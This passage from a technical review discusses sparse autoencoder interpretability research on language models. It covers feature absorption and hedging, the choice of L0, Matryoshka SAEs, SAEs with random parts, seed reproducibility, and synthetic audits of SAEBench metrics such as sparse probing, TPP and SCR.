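They say their toy model reproduces a pattern they had already seen in real SAEs. It has four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. The team then made one feature, the child, fire only when another, the parent, was on. The parent was on for 25% of inputs and the child for 5%. The parent's latent did not fire when the child was on, so it missed a fifth of the parent's appearances, and the child's latent took on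 the sum of both directions. If decoder directions have length 1, this replaces two latents at strength 1 with one at 1.41, so the penalty falls from 2 to 1.41 with no loss of accuracy. The team also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting, whereas Tang and colleagues' theorem, which has no sparsity penalty, shows only that absorption is possible.

A further prediction is that if the "short" latent in Gemma has absorbed the first-letter feature, its direction should contain some of the "starts with S" direction, and the model should rely on that part to spell the word. The "short" latent would have no special role in spelling if the S latent had merely missed a few words.

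To check, Chanin and colleagues trained a probe to find the S direction. The "short" latent's cosine similarity with that direction was only 0.12, a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. Removing it had no significant effect once they had taken out its S component. This is strong evidence of absorption for one word.

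They used a cruder measure to estimate how common absorption is. They took words that the probe classified correctly but the first-letter latents missed, and counted absorption if one other latent had by far the largest effect on spelling and a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, about one random direction in nine would pass that similarity threshold, so the test relies mostly on the size of the effect. However, the measure misses cases where several latents share the absorption. Every SAE they tested showed some absorption, and SAEs with more latents or a lower L0 showed more, as we'd expect if sparsity causes it.

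### Adding latents to see what moves

Hedging occurs when a latent mixes in features that the SAE has no room for. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied it first in a toy model with one latent and two features. When the features were independent, the latent matched one of them exactly. When the second feature could appear only alongside the first, the latent's direction also included about a quarter as much of the second as of the first. When the features tended not to occur together, it included a negative amount of the second.

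This suggests a test that doesn't require knowing the true features. If existing latents contain traces of missing features, giving those features their own latents should remove those traces from the existing ones. Absorption wouldn't have this effect, because in the toy model it changes the parent latent's encoder but not its decoder.

The team trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, added 64 latents to each, and continued training. They also continued training the original SAEs on the same text without the additions. If $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two resulting decoder directions for original latent $i$, the hedging score is

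$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\lVert P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i\rVert - \lVert P_{\text{rand}}\,\delta_i\rVert\Big),$$

where $L$ is the number of original latents, $P_{\text{new}}$ keeps the part of the change that lies along the new latents, and $P_{\text{rand}}$ does the same for 64 random directions. On Gemma, the score was above zero at every size from 128 to 65,536 latents, and much higher in the smaller SAEs, as the toy model predicted.

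Both results are weaker than they look. Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, because a language model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Trained latents tend to lie along those high-variance directions, so changes in the old latents would overlap with the new ones more than with random directions even without hedging. The trend with size is also partly built into the test. Adding 64 latents to an SAE with 128 enlarges it by half, while adding them to one with 65,536 enlarges it by 0.1%, so we'd expect the average latent to change less in the larger SAE under almost any theory. Adding latents in proportion to the SAE's size would be a fairer test.

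A smaller experiment is more convincing, though it provides only one example. The team added a single latent to an SAE that had 8,192 latents, and the new latent came to fire on links to CSS files (which control a web page's appearance). The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links. Hedging predicts this kind of loss in a closely related latent, but a general reshuffling of latents would give no reason to expect it there.

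### Too few active latents

Before *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), researchers already knew that SAEs with a low L0 did poorly on practical tasks. The paper uses a toy model to explain why. The model has 50 features with perpendicular directions and correlated activations, and 11 are active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed in features correlated with its own. With an L0 of 18, many latents were correct, but others mixed features together.

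When L0 is too low, SAEs learn the wrong features because of the training objective. At an L0 of 5, an SAE built by hand from the true features had a squared error of 4.88, while the trained SAE with the wrong features had an error of 2.73. In a smaller model with two active features on average, training started from the true features with L0 set slightly too low, at 1.8, and moved away from them. It has also been proven that when L0 is too low, the true features aren't even a local minimum of the error.

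Latents that mix in the same features point in more similar directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore measured the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. This average was lowest at the true L0 in the toy model, and anyone can calculate it for a language model.

They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b at many L0 values. They also scored the SAEs on more than 100 probing tasks, which test how well a few latents can detect a labeled concept. In Llama, the similarity had a clear minimum, much like the toy model's. In Gemma's layer 5, it was low and nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values. In both models, probing worked best at an L0 of about 200, near the "elbow" below which similarity rises sharply.

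This is a partial success. The toy model results suggested using the minimum, but the rule that fits both language models uses the elbow, which looks like an adjustment made after seeing the results. Absorption could produce the same rise in similarity. It becomes more common at low L0 and makes the child latents more alike by adding the parent's direction to all of them. So the test is better evidence that something goes wrong at low L0 than that mixing is the cause.

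It is also unclear whether a language model has one correct L0. In their absorption study, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter latents at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2b's layers, far below 200, though the best value varied by letter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that an L0 of 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others. They recommend the similarity measure mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values, which would still be useful because many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

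### A remedy that worked on Gemma

If the pressure for sparsity causes absorption, changing that pressure should reduce absorption. In a Matryoshka SAE, a small group of latents has to reconstruct the input on its own. A general latent in that group can't stay inactive on "short", because the group may not contain the specific latent that would fire instead.

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) first tested Matryoshka SAEs on a tree of 20 artificial features. An ordinary SAE showed absorption, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the features almost exactly. The test was generous, because both SAEs had the right number of latents and they steered the Matryoshka SAE toward the true L0.

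The remedy also worked without that help. In a small language model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE's latent for female words stopped firing on "Lily" once the SAE was large enough to have a latent for that name. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a latent for "Lily" and a general latent that still fired on it. On Gemma-2-2b, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, Matryoshka SAEs had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs. They typically used one latent for each first letter, while BatchTopK SAEs used three. However, Matryoshka SAEs explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train.

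Of the toy findings here, this one transferred best to real language models. The team predicted that a particular failure would change, and it changed greatly in a model whose true features nobody had supplied. Most of the measurements concern spelling, though, and other kinds of concepts could behave differently.

Matryoshka SAEs also beat the alternatives on two tests of whether latents isolate a concept. One removes a misleading association, such as the link between nurses and women, and the other checks whether deleting the latents for one concept affects other concepts. Chanin later audited both tests and concluded that researchers shouldn't use either to evaluate SAEs. The better probing results don't depend on these tests, but Matryoshka SAEs beat all the alternatives on probing only at low L0.

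According to the hedging study, a Matryoshka SAE's smallest groups should suffer from hedging because they are in effect very narrow SAEs. Hedging adds some of the child features to the parent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, which suggests balancing the two by giving the small groups less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the small group made the errors nearly cancel.

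Chanin and colleagues tried the idea on Gemma-2-2b with five groups and ten random starts per setting. An SAE that gave each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one beat both the standard Matryoshka SAE and the ordinary SAE on probing and on keeping each concept in few latents. This fits the prediction that a weight between the two extremes is best. However, tuning an extra setting often helps a little, whatever the reason.

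### SAEs with random parts

All these comparisons depend on proxy metrics, and Korznikov and colleagues asked whether such metrics can tell a trained SAE from one that couldn't learn properly. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3-8B while restricting one part to random values:

- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay random and only the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
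- With a frozen encoder, each latent's reading stays random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

These restricted SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on the interpretability proxy, which is based on written descriptions of latents, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The causal editing test swaps latents to change one fact but not another, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still stating that people there speak French.

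However, no single restricted SAE did this well on everything. The 0.69 comes from a frozen decoder and the 0.73 from a soft-frozen one, as the full scores for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma's layer 12 show:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
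| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Random guessing scores 0.5 on the probing tasks, so the gaps are proportionally larger when scores are measured from chance. With five latents, the fully trained SAE scored 0.35 above chance and the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.22 above it.

The causal editing score has a similar floor. It averages success at changing one fact with success at leaving others alone, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. On Llama, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and probed at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, and the fully trained version scored 0.527. On Gemma's layer 19, trained SAEs scored 0.51. The near-ties there and on Llama therefore mean that editing barely worked with any SAE. The near-tie on Gemma's layer 12 is more informative because both scores, 0.72 and 0.73, are well above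 0.5.

But the soft-frozen SAE behind that tie was far from random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned part of length 0.6, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. If that part lies along a real feature, the latent's similarity with the feature is about 0.6, or 29 times the typical overlap between random directions in this space. The latent would fail a recovery threshold of 0.8 but still carry a lot of information about the feature. The SAE's encoder could also learn when each latent should fire. Keeping the directions closer to their starting points reduced the editing score only slowly, to 0.71 at a similarity of 0.9 and 0.68 at 0.95, so editing evidently doesn't require accurate directions.

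Korznikov and colleagues' own statistics are also evidence against the claim that the restricted SAEs match trained ones. Fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each SAE had only three runs, so the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons is weak evidence that the SAEs perform equally well.

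The results still support a serious criticism of the metrics. An interpretability score of 0.90 can't be good evidence that an SAE has found the model's features if an SAE with mostly random directions scores 0.88. But we can't infer from these scores how many features the trained SAE found. It could have found many more than the mostly random one without scoring much higher. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods and not a verdict against SAEs. There doesn't seem to be a published reply yet.

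A related experiment randomized the language model instead of the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights had latents about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. A random network still receives real text, so its activations reflect which words are present, and an SAE can find latents for those words. According to a commenter's summary in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the automated scoring of explanations. Either way, a latent with a good description may reflect the text more than anything the model learned.

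### Different seeds, different features

If the activations allow only one set of features, and SAEs find all of them, then two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same features. Researchers don't need to know the true features to check this. They can train SAEs that differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* counts a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder both match it to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, two SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their latents. Two smaller SAEs on Pythia-160m shared 42%. With nine seeds, about 35% of an average SAE's latents still appeared in none of the others. Many of these had good descriptions, so a convincing explanation doesn't mean a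 latent will reappear. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee the same features in every run either.

The result is strong evidence against the idea that an SAE finds all of a model's features. It's weaker evidence that the unshared latents are wrong. Suppose a model had a million features and two perfect SAEs each learned a random 131,000 of them. The SAEs would share only about 13% of their latents, even though every latent would be correct. Real SAEs favor common features, so we'd expect more overlap, but a shortage of latents could still explain some of the disagreement.

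The ranking of SAE designs on artificial benchmarks may not hold on GPT-2. On the artificial benchmarks, TopK SAEs usually recovered the most features, and ReLU SAEs recovered none on the Linear Representation Bench. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed across seeds more than TopK SAEs did. The L1 SAEs could be consistently wrong. But if TopK SAEs recovered nearly all of GPT-2's features, as they did on the simplest artificial data, their runs should agree closely.

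Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a latent had, on average, about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. This is much higher than 30%, but they used a smaller model and smaller SAEs and compared only decoder directions. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none.

Deleting the unstable latents hurt reconstruction and next-word prediction far less than deleting stable ones, even when the team deleted four times as many unstable latents to allow for their firing less often. Word fragments appeared more often in descriptions of unstable latents, while phrases and broader meanings appeared more often in descriptions of stable ones.

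Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that unstable latents are different ways of dividing the same region of activation space. They built a synthetic model in which SAEs recover the region spanned by a group of features but not the individual features. In GPT-2, the unstable latents from different seeds occupied similar regions. But each region had an effective size of around 60% of the 768 dimensions, and any two regions that large overlap heavily. A classifier trained to recognize unstable directions in one SAE worked about as well on another, which is better evidence.

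*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) similarly concludes that an SAE's functional behavior doesn't guarantee that its features are reproducible. Two SAEs can therefore be equally useful for some task and still learn different features.

### Against supervised probes

Supervised probes are a more demanding baseline than restricted SAEs. In the absorption study, no SAE matched a linear probe at identifying first letters. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared SAEs and probes across many more concepts. According to the hedging study's summary of that paper, simple probes beat SAEs on both familiar and new kinds of data, even when the probes had very few training examples.

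Probes learn from labels, so it is unsurprising that they win when labels are plentiful. SAEs should have done better when labels were scarce, because picking out the right latent in a good SAE takes far fewer examples than fitting a weight for each of thousands of dimensions. Their loss in that setting is better evidence that the latents don't match the concepts people test for. But the model's own features might not match those concepts either, in which case an SAE could recover the features correctly and still lose.

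Results on steering, which changes a model's behavior by adding a direction to its activations, are more disputed. On a benchmark called AxBench, simple baselines steered models better than SAEs did, but *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a reply arguing that SAEs can outperform them.

Chanin and colleagues suspect that hedging and absorption are among the main reasons SAEs perform worse than probes. Both failures occur in language models, but we can't infer from this how much of the performance gap they cause. Researchers could measure this by reducing one failure at a time and checking how much the gap shrinks on the same concepts.

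## Using synthetic answers to check the metrics used on real models

To measure how far a fix narrows the gap between SAEs and probes, we need scores that reliably rise when an SAE improves. Many current scores come from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for SAEs on language models. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues applied its eight metrics to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. On Gemma-2-2b, at the usual L0 values, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight, even though they reconstructed activations slightly less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs.

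All eight SAEBench metrics are proxies. Chanin, who helped build the benchmark, later tested three of them on artificial data, where he could compare each score with the truth.

### Three metrics, step by step

Sparse probing measures whether an SAE concentrates a concept in a few latents:

1. Collect texts with a yes-or-no label, such as whether a biography describes a nurse.
2. Run them through the language model and the SAE, and average each latent's value over each text.
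3. Keep the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between the "yes" and "no" texts.
4. Train a simple classifier on those $k$ numbers alone and report its accuracy on new texts.

SAEBench originally had 35 tasks of this kind. A newer version called sae-probes, which follows the method of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, has 113.

The other two metrics come from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether different concepts use different latents. Researchers train one classifier per concept, for example one for each of several professions. They find the $N$ latents that matter most to the accountant classifier, set them to zero, and record how much accuracy every classifier loses. After doing the same for each profession, they calculate

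$$\text{TPP} = (\text{average loss for the targeted concept}) - (\text{average loss for the other concepts}).$$

If the targeted classifiers lose 20 percentage points on average and the others lose 4, the score is 0.16.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading association. Its training data contain only male professors and female nurses, so it can use gender to predict profession. Researchers set the $N$ latents most closely linked to gender to zero, then test the classifier on biographies in which gender and profession are unrelated:

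$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. If that is 95%, and removing the latents raises the biased classifier's accuracy from 65% to 77%, the score is 0.4.

The choice of $N$ matters a great deal. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 for their main results and saw similar trends for values from 5 to 50, while Chanin treats 10 as standard.

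### Comparing the scores with the truth

Chanin trained 35 SAEs, covering five designs at seven L0 values, on SynthSAEBench, the artificial dataset with 16,384 linear features arranged partly in trees. He built a synthetic version of each metric. For sparse probing, the question "is this person a nurse?" became "is feature 1,347 on?" Some tasks combined two or three features, because a human concept such as "the letter L" might cover separate features for the capital and lowercase letters. For TPP, four sibling features in a tree replaced the professions. For SCR, pairs of features from different trees replaced profession and gender.

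He also added several controls. The SAEs had 4,096 latents, so he assumed they would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. He used tasks about the other 12,288 features as a negative control, since a score on features outside an SAE's dictionary shouldn't indicate how well it learned the features inside it. (SCR has no such control, because the rare features almost never occur together.) He also included three deliberately broken SAEs, with random weights or shuffled decoder directions, and an oracle whose latents were the 4,096 most common features with exactly the right directions and values.

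The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and the MCC (the average match between latents and true directions) across the 35 trained SAEs. A value of +1 means the metric ranks the SAEs in the same order as the MCC, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Metric and tasks | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (k = 1, 4, 16), single features | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
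| Sparse probing, combinations of features | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
| Sparse probing, single features outside the dictionary | +0.01 | +0.23 | +0.19 |
| TPP (N = 10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP, features outside the dictionary | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |
| SCR (N = 10, 100, 500) | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best, reaching +0.87 on combinations of features and staying low on the single-feature control. But some of its tasks were too easy. With 16 latents and a single feature to detect, almost all trained SAEs were more than 99% accurate, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

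TPP at its standard setting was essentially unrelated to the MCC. At every setting, it tracked the MCC more closely on features outside the dictionary than on features inside it. Chanin suspects it responds to mixing between the features an SAE has learned and those it has missed.

These results depend on which ground-truth measure we use, F1 or the MCC. F1 measures whether latents fire at the right times. Its correlation with TPP was −0.69 at the standard setting, and its correlation with sparse probing on single features with 16 latents was −0.22. Chanin leniently counts a metric as successful if it tracks either measure. In most designs, raising L0 lowered F1 but left the MCC level or slightly higher, so a metric that only rewarded high L0 could correlate fairly well with the MCC. Comparing SAEs at the same L0 would show how much of sparse probing's success comes from this effect.

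### How a perfect SAE can lose

SCR had a fairly high correlation of +0.65 at $N = 10$. But the oracle scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even though no SAE could match the 4,096 features better than the oracle.

Chanin doesn't explain this, but a small example shows one way it could happen. Suppose a classifier gives one point for the target feature and one for the spurious feature. Its training examples have both features or neither, so they score 2 or 0. Any cutoff between 0 and 2 separates them, and training will probably put it near the middle. The test then uses all four combinations of the two features equally often, and an unbiased classifier gets every example right:

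| Cutoff | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after perfect removal | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 points | 75% | 100% | 1 |
| 1.1 points | 75% | 50% | −1 |

With the higher cutoff, removing the spurious feature leaves every example with at most one point, so the classifier never detects the target. An SAE that removed nothing would score 0, higher than the perfect SAE. The classifier fails because setting a latent to zero makes its feature look absent, and nobody adjusts the cutoff afterwards.

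The effect may be milder on real biographies, because every person in that dataset is labeled male or female, and removing latents for both could leave the activation between the two, where the old cutoff still works. So the oracle's result is strong evidence that SCR can penalize correct latents, but weaker evidence about how often it does so on text.

SCR's correlation was −0.31 at $N = 50$, within the range Karvonen and colleagues considered reliable. Its negative correlations at large settings are easier to dismiss, because removing 500 latents affects an eighth of the dictionary, and they had already found that the usual differences between designs no longer hold there. SCR is also sensitive to details that have nothing to do with the SAE. In one run that included the broken SAEs and the oracle, raising the classifier's training batch size from 16 to 64 lowered the correlation from +0.79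 to +0.54.

### A second loop

Using artificial data to judge metrics creates a second loop, on top of the one between theory and benchmark:

1. Researchers use a synthetic generator to approve a metric.
2. They use the metric to rank SAE designs on language models.
3. They treat agreement between that ranking and the generator's ranking as evidence that the generator is realistic.

Matryoshka SAEs had good latents but poor reconstruction on both benchmarks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had already taken the third step by counting this as a sign that SynthSAEBench is realistic.

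A bias shared by the metric and the benchmark could make this loop confirm itself. Suppose sparse probing favors SAEs with broad, general latents, whatever features a model has. SynthSAEBench may favor such SAEs too, because its most common features are general. Sparse probing scores would then track recovery on the artificial data, and the same designs would score best on Gemma. The agreement would look like evidence about Gemma's features even though those features had not affected it.

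Matryoshka SAEs led on five metrics, but two of them were TPP and SCR, which Chanin concludes researchers should avoid. If he is right, Matryoshka's lead on those two was never good evidence of better latents, and the match between the two benchmarks supports SynthSAEBench less than it seemed to. That weakens the case against TPP and SCR, to the extent that that case relies on SynthSAEBench being realistic. Matryoshka's other leads were on sparse probing, absorption and RAVEL (the causal editing test that tries to make a model place Paris in Japan). Of these three, only sparse probing has passed a synthetic check.

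It is somewhat reassuring that any metrics failed the audit. If the generator and the metrics had shared all their assumptions, we'd expect the metrics that favored the same design to pass.

The controls limit the circularity in different ways. The oracle test can use unrealistic features, because a metric for correct latents should score them highly on any data. But the synthetic version of the metric must be fair, and the cutoff example casts some doubt on that. The out-of-dictionary tasks can show when a metric responds to something other than the features an SAE has learned. But they depend on a clear separation between learned and missing features, and hedging puts traces of missing features into many latents.

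### Changing the generator

A result that holds on only one generator may reflect that generator's settings. Chanin therefore repeated the tests on three variants of SynthSAEBench, training five new SAEs on each. In one variant, features fired half as often; in another, they fired 50% more often; and in the third, their strengths varied much more.

| Generator | Sparse probing, trained SAEs | SCR, trained SAEs | TPP, with broken SAEs and oracle |
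|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.49 | +0.65 | +0.18 |
| More varied strengths | +0.90 | +0.90 | +0.75 |
| Features fire half as often | 0.00 | +0.30 | +0.65 |
| Features fire 1.5 times as often | +1.00 | −0.10 | +0.77 |

All of these are correlations with the MCC on features inside the dictionary, at the standard settings. Chanin emphasizes SCR's swing from +0.90 to −0.10 and argues that noise in the choice of tasks can't explain it. However, the choice of SAEs also adds noise, and there were only five per variant. Two unrelated rankings of five items typically have a correlation of about 0.5, positive or negative, and reach +0.90 or more about 4% of the time. The swing is a reason for caution about SCR, but it could partly be due to chance.

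The same caution applies to sparse probing, which had a correlation of zero on one variant. Chanin attributes this to an irregular relationship between L0 and the MCC and doesn't count it as a failure. With five SAEs, though, 0.00 and −0.10 are practically the same result, so it's hard to call the first harmless and the second a serious fault.

TPP's correlations were much higher on all three variants than on the original data. They include the broken SAEs and the oracle, which makes the test easier because a metric can do well just by separating broken SAEs from working ones. Even so, a researcher who had started with one of the variants might have approved TPP. Results on the negative control, which uses single features outside the dictionary, also changed. Sparse probing's correlation there rose from +0.23 to between +0.67 and +0.73 on the two variants with higher firing rates or more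 varied strengths. It had passed that control on the original data partly because those features fired so rarely.

### Two checks on a real model

Some faults show up without any ground truth. If a metric gives the same SAE very different scores on different runs, researchers can't use a single run to compare SAEs. Chanin ran each metric five times on one SAE for Gemma-2-2b, changing only the random seed, and worked out how far apart two single-run scores have to be before the difference is probably real:

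| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | about 0.04 |

TPP's smallest reliable difference is larger than its average score, so a single run at this setting is nearly useless. SCR varies less between runs. Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs led on it by 30–40%, which is probably too large a lead to be noise.

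The other check tracks scores during training. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens (words or word fragments) and tested them at 28 points. Sparse probing scores rose. TPP scores rose slightly at $N = 10$ but fell for all four SAEs at $N = 50$ and above. SCR scores fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even at $N = 10$.

This seems to contradict Karvonen and colleagues' 2024 study, in which both scores rose during training with $N = 50$. But that study tracked SAEs from before training to about 200 million tokens, and most of the improvement came in the first 20 million. Chanin measured trends only after the first 100 million. Both findings can be right if the scores rise quickly at first and then slowly decline. Chanin suggests the decline means that an untrained SAE would beat a trained one, but that wouldn't follow in this case.

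The check also assumes that longer training gives an SAE better latents. Longer training usually improves reconstruction, but an SAE can reconstruct better by learning the wrong features, as happened when L0 was too low. If absorption or hedging grew worse late in training, a falling score would be correct. Researchers could test this assumption on SynthSAEBench by measuring how well the SAE recovers the true features throughout training.

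An earlier result had also given reason for caution about TPP. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a language model with random weights got higher TPP scores than SAEs trained on the finished model. The researchers cautioned against reading much into this, because classifiers on the random model were less accurate even before any disruption. Lower initial accuracy leaves less room for a drop, which should reduce TPP, but weaker classifiers may also be easier to disrupt, which would raise it.

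### What sparse probing can't see

Chanin also broke a real SAE for Gemma-2-2b. In one version, he shuffled the decoder so that each latent had another latent's direction. In another, he replaced the weights with random ones but kept L0 the same. He then ran a reduced set of tests that included RAVEL and automated interpretation, the proxy based on written descriptions of latents.

| SAE | Sparse probing, five latents | Automated interpretation | TPP, N = 10 | SCR, N = 10 | RAVEL |
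|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.046 | 0.208 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.004 | −0.002 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.002 | −0.002 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder gave every latent the wrong direction, yet scores for sparse probing and automated interpretation barely changed. Both scores depend only on when latents fire, which the encoder determines. The high scores for random weights, like those for Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs, show that 0.74 on sparse probing can mean very little.

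Sparse probing tracked the MCC well on artificial data, even though the MCC measures decoder directions and sparse probing ignores them. This is probably because normally trained SAEs with good encoders tend to have good decoders too. The correlation therefore depends as much on the SAEs tested as on the metric. If a new design improved the encoder but harmed the decoder, the sparse probing score would reflect only the improvement.

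TPP and SCR did detect the shuffled decoder. If researchers follow the advice to drop them, RAVEL will be the only audited metric left that would detect it. But SynthSAEBench can't be used to check RAVEL, because its activations are artificial and there are no later layers through which an edit could change an answer. It can't be used to check automated interpretation either, because it has no text to describe. A network with known variables could in principle support a test like RAVEL, but the networks in InterpBench have too few features for SAEs.

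### Using a metric that passed

The results support using sparse probing to choose between clearly different SAEs of familiar designs, preferably in the sae-probes version and at similar L0 values. But the score isn't a reliable measure of the share of features recovered, since accuracy above 99% occurred across a wide range of MCC values.

These checks don't justify relying on small differences in scores either. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAE variants on Gemma-2-2b, using three random seeds for each, and calculated 34 scores for each. Only seven scores showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than random variation. Four of those measured reconstruction or how many latents were in use, two came from sae-probes, and one came from RAVEL. On sparse probing with one latent, a different variant scored best for each seed.

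The synthetic tasks also assume that the concepts people label are simple combinations of a model's features, since no task involves more than three. If Gemma recognizes nurses through 50 features, an SAE that recovered all 50 could still score badly when researchers allow it only one or five latents. The correlation of +0.87 can't rule this out, because Chanin built the tasks from the same features he used to score recovery.
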